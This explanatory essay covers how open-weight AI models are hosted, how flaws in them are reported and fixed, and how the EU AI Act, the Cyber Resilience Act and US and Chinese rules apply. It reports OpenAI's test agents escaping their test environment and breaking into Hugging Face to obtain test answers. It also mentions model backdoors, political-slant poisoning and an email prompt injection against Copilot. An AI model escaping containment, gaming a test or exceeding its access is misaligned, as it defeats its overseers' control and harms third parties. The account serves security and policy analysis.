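The hub also decides which models to remove, not always consistently. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in early October Hugging Face took down a model advertised for cyberattacks but left up similar ones, including others from the same account. The company did not answer questions about the difference. The decision is easier when a model contains a trojan hidden from the user, since no honest uploader would defend it. Suspected backdoors in the weights are harder to judge because scanners raise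 false alarms, and a wrongful takedown would break software that relies on the model.

Version control lets users see when a file changed and return to an earlier version, but it doesn't give a hub such as Hugging Face a way to repair models. If Hugging Face replaced a fine-tuner's weights with corrected ones, the hash would change and users would have good reason to suspect tampering. The hub can instead post a warning, disable the repository or ask the fine-tuner to act.

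Hugging Face could do more to warn users of derivative models. When a developer reports a flaw, the hub could put a notice on the page of every model listed as built from the flawed one. Some uploaders omit the original model or name the wrong one, but researchers are developing ways to tell from a model's weights which model it was built from. The UK AI Security Institute says people can get around these methods with some effort, and that the main obstacle to using them is probably building them into distribution platforms. Even a complete record of derivatives on Hugging Face would leave out copies on ModelScope, in Ollama's library or on a company's private server.

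### The 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, intruders broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they used a malicious dataset to run code on a machine that processed uploads. They then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. They accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services.

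The intruders were AI agents. OpenAI (2026) announced five days later that the agents ran on its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability, with their usual refusals reduced, when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems.

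Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or demo apps. It made a stronger claim about its container images and published software packages, calling them "verified clean". Checking a few software packages against their source is far easier than checking millions of models that other people uploaded. Tampering is also unlikely because the agents were trying to pass a test, and changing a public model would not have helped them.

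An intruder with a different aim and access to the stored models could have replaced a popular model under its real name, and users would have trusted it because of the account it came from. They could have detected the change by checking the developer's signature, if the signing key was kept outside the hub, or by comparing the model's hash with one they had recorded before the break-in.

Access tokens let software act on behalf of an account. Anyone who has stolen one that permits uploads can also replace the account owner's models without breaking into the hub again. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their tokens as a precaution. It had given similar advice after an earlier incident. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* reports that intruders in that incident might have obtained secrets stored with demo apps.

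The response also showed the benefits of having one operator. Hugging Face closed the two flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials without users having to install anything. If thousands of small hubs had run the same processing code, each would have had to do this itself.

### Nvidia's agreement to buy the hub

Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The sale has not gone through. Fortune (2026), citing a securities filing, reports that the companies expect to complete it in the first half of 2027.

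In the announcement, Huang promised that the hub would stay open to models from every developer and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. He also said Nvidia could help improve the hub's safety and model evaluation. The money could help a lot, because testing how models behave after quantization takes much more computing than scanning files for known malware.

Nvidia, the buyer, is also the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub, with more than 500 models there. After the sale, it would own the company that decides how prominently to warn users about a flaw in an Nvidia model, and whether to disable a competitor's model. There is no evidence that Nvidia would misuse that position, and open misuse would drive developers away. But the announcement doesn't name anyone outside Nvidia who could enforce its promises. Users who don't want to rely on those promises can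 keep their own copies of the models they need.

### How people report a flaw in a model

Someone who finds a flaw in a runtime can usually report it to the maintainers and ask for a CVE number. It is less obvious whom to tell about a flaw in a model. The original developer may have a security contact, but the fault may come from a fine-tuner with an anonymous account or from whoever quantized the model. The hub also accepts reports, but it can't retrain the model.

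The CVE system does cover some AI products. For example, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which let a specially written email make the assistant leak data, has the number CVE-2025-32711. A backdoor in one named release of a model could plausibly get a number as well, since the xz Utils backdoor did. Flaws in weights still fit the system badly, for several reasons:

- A CVE entry describes a definite weakness, but a model may misbehave on 3% of prompts of one kind, and people may disagree about whether that is a flaw or just poor quality.
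- The entry lists affected versions. For a popular model these could include tens of thousands of derivatives, some of which no longer have the flaw.
- It normally points to a fixed version, which may not exist.

Political slant would probably never qualify, because it gives an attacker nothing to exploit.

Longpre and colleagues proposed a broader system in 2025, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. People who find flaws would fill in a standard report, developers would promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith, and a coordination centre would pass each report to every developer it might affect. Sharing reports this way would be particularly useful for open-weight models, because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on related models. The centre could warn the fine-tuners it knew about, but they would still have to retest and rebuild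 their models themselves.

A model bill of materials, a machine-readable file that lists a product's components, would help users find out whether a warning concerns them. CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used formats for software bills of materials, already have fields for AI models and datasets. If a company's assistant runs on a 4-bit copy of a fine-tuned model, its bill of materials could identify the copy, the fine-tuned model and the original model by name and hash. When the original developer announced a flaw, the company could search the bills of materials for all its products for the original model's name or hash and find the assistant within minutes.

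A bill of materials is only as accurate as what people enter, and one missing entry can hide every earlier model in the chain. It also can't show whether fine-tuning removed a flaw. It would still be a large improvement for companies that don't know which models they run.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers whose models were on the EU market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. The duties fall on whoever develops a model and places it on the EU market, so a hub does not take them on just by storing the files.

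A provider has to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source providers can be exempt from the first two duties. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* lists the conditions: a free and open-source licence, a model offered free of charge, and public access to its weights, architecture and instructions for use. Exempt providers therefore don't have to inform companies that build on the model, although the required public access gives those companies some of the same information.

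Models with "systemic risk" don't get the exemption. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times that many. Providers of systemic-risk models have to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the authorities. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that because developers can hardly monitor an open-weight model after release, the code encourages them to focus on safeguards before release and on telling later users about the risks.

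Most people who modify a model have no such duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a fine-tuner becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Mondaq reports that if the original figure is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for any other.

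These limits are far too high to cover the attacks that researchers have demonstrated. Waight and colleagues made Llama 2 13B's answers more favorable to Beijing by training it on 6,400 news items. At 1,000 tokens each, that is 6.4 million tokens, whereas Meta trained the model on 2 trillion. The computing needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so a fine-tuner would need about 670 billion tokens to reach a third of the computing used in the original training. That is about 100,000 times as many tokens as Waight's team used. A lower limit would cover more attackers in theory, but it would also burden thousands of students and small companies, and someone who uploads a poisoned model anonymously is unlikely to file documentation.

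Responsibility can also move to the company that uses a model. According to Freshfields, if a developer clearly excludes use in the EU and another company builds the model into a system it sells there, the second company counts as the model's provider. It might then have to document a model it did not train.

These duties do not require a developer to tell every downloader about a flaw or supply a corrected model. The Commission can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses. Withdrawing published weights would close the official download page, but recalling them would depend on people choosing to delete their copies.

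### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is closer to a duty to fix things. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, their manufacturers have had to report any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the deadlines:

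1. An early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem.
2. General information and a first assessment within 72 hours.
3. A final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available or, for an incident, within a month of the second report.

The reports go to national cybersecurity teams and to ENISA. The Act also requires manufacturers to inform affected users and tell them what they can do. Organisations that support open-source projects without selling them, which the Act calls stewards, have reporting duties to the extent that they take part in development.

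The Act covers only flaws that attackers are known to be using. Nobody had reported attacks through this year's Transformers and Ollama flaws, so the Act would not have shortened the delays of two or three months in announcing them, even if it had applied in time.

The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027 (Fermigier, 2026, *Cyber Resilience Act*). Manufacturers will then have to provide free security updates, normally for at least five years, and list the software components in their products. They will also have to check third-party components, including open-source ones, and report any flaws they find to the maintainers. That could bring runtime developers a steady flow of reports.

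The Act's effect on model weights is uncertain. It defines software as computer code, which fits Ollama much better than a file of numbers. A company that sells a program with a model inside is more clearly responsible, because the model is part of its product. Someone who publishes weights for free is probably outside the Act. Fermigier reports that the final text and the Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026 exempt individual contributors and projects that make no money. The Act also excludes web services, which would seem to include a hub's website.

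### Rules in the United States and China

No US federal law requires the developer of an open-weight model to warn its users or repair it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and mainly concerns catastrophic harm, so a coding model that quietly inserts flaws would normally fall outside it.

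China has a stricter rule for ordinary software. Since September 2021, makers of network products have had to report security flaws to the government within two days of learning about them, repair them promptly and tell users who need to install an update. These duties apply whether or not anyone is exploiting the flaw. The rule predates today's open-weight models and suits the software that runs a model better than the model's weights. China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover services built on both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues find that the measures concentrate on issues such as content control, intellectual property and users' rights.

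### Proposals for reaching more users

**Staged release** would let a developer find flaws while it can still correct every copy. A small group of testers gets the model first, then a larger group uses it through a hosted service, and the public gets the weights last. OpenAI did something similar in 2019, when it released four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months, starting with the smallest. Its concern was misuse, but the same delay could give testers time to find a backdoor or a serious bug. The UK AI Security Institute rates audits with full access to the weights as one of the two most important measures for open-weight models, though it calls its ratings best guesses. A leak can cut a staged release short. Meta gave the first Llama model only to approved researchers in 2023, and someone leaked it within about a week. Testers would also miss a backdoor if they never tried its trigger, and staged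 release doesn't address changes that other people make to the model later.

**A signed update channel** would deal with flaws found after release. The user's software would regularly check for a new version, verify the developer's signature and install it. Google already updates Gemini Nano, a small model that runs inside Chrome, in much this way. A model on someone's own computer can therefore be updated centrally if the user's software includes an updater. The channel would easily reach unmodified copies, but fine-tuned and quantized ones would need their own channels.

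Such a channel would be a valuable target, because whoever held the signing key could send a malicious model to everyone. Requiring signatures from two of three separately held keys would reduce the danger. If each key has an independent 1% chance of theft in a year, the chance that at least two are stolen is $3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3$, or about 1 in 3,400. The requirement would not help if one insider could persuade two key holders to sign a bad update.

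Developers could email **notices to registered downloaders** to announce a flaw. Hugging Face already lets developers require people to log in and accept conditions before downloading a model, and it gives developers those people's email addresses. Some models already require registration, so their developers could start immediately. But the list only includes people who downloaded the original, so it misses most users of quantized copies from other accounts. Some honest users would also avoid a model that required them to identify themselves.

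**A support period** is a promise to repair flaws until a stated date. Ordinary software has had support periods for decades, and they help a hospital or a bank plan when to replace a product. Developers of open-weight models rarely offer one. Keeping several old models repaired would be expensive, especially if the only reliable repair was retraining from scratch. Developers could instead promise, at little cost, to announce known flaws for five years and say which newer model to move to.

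Developers have also tried using licences to require updates. The 2022 licence for Stable Diffusion, an image model, required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Özcan and colleagues point out that such terms are hard to enforce, citing reports of Chinese military use of Meta's models despite a ban in the licence. Without a way to deliver updates, a clause like this mostly reaches people who would have updated anyway.

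### The dispute over central control

In *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, Eiras and colleagues argue that the benefits of openness outweigh its risks because outside researchers can study the models, people can adapt them to needs that large companies ignore, and no single company controls access. Critics reply that publication is irreversible. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models "come with no undo button" and want developers to publish weights only after showing that the risks are under control. Much of this argument concerns misuse and benefits to society, so neither conclusion applies directly to the security of someone running a model in good faith.

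The Hugging Face intrusion showed both a benefit and a drawback of central control. Afterwards, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model that had taken part and restricted access to it, which it could not have done if the weights had been published. While responding to the attack, Hugging Face's staff asked hosted models to help analyse it, but the logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters, which made sense for most customers, blocked the requests. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead, which also kept the stolen credentials private.

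Central updates can fail on a much larger scale. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. In 2020, hackers hid a backdoor in an update to SolarWinds' network software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. Their machines accepted the update because it carried the company's valid digital signature.

A rough calculation helps compare these dangers with leaving flaws in place. Suppose a central updater fixes a flaw immediately, but 1% of its updates are bad and each takes three days to reverse. Each update then exposes each copy to a bad version for an average of 0.03 days. If users have to install the fix themselves and half don't do so for a year, the average exposure to the old flaw is about 182 days. Central updating would do more harm only if a day with a bad update were about 6,000 times as harmful as a day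 with the old flaw. That seems unlikely if the fault is accidental, but it is possible if the update is malicious, because the attacker could take over every machine at once, while many old flaws are never exploited.

The case for central updating is therefore strongest where the updater is hard to compromise and users can refuse a bad version. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require ordinary software to install security updates automatically by default where suitable, and to let users postpone them or turn them off. A runtime could do the same for models by installing signed corrections by default, keeping the previous weights so that users can go back, and leaving pinned versions alone. A small business that never checks for updates would still get the fix.
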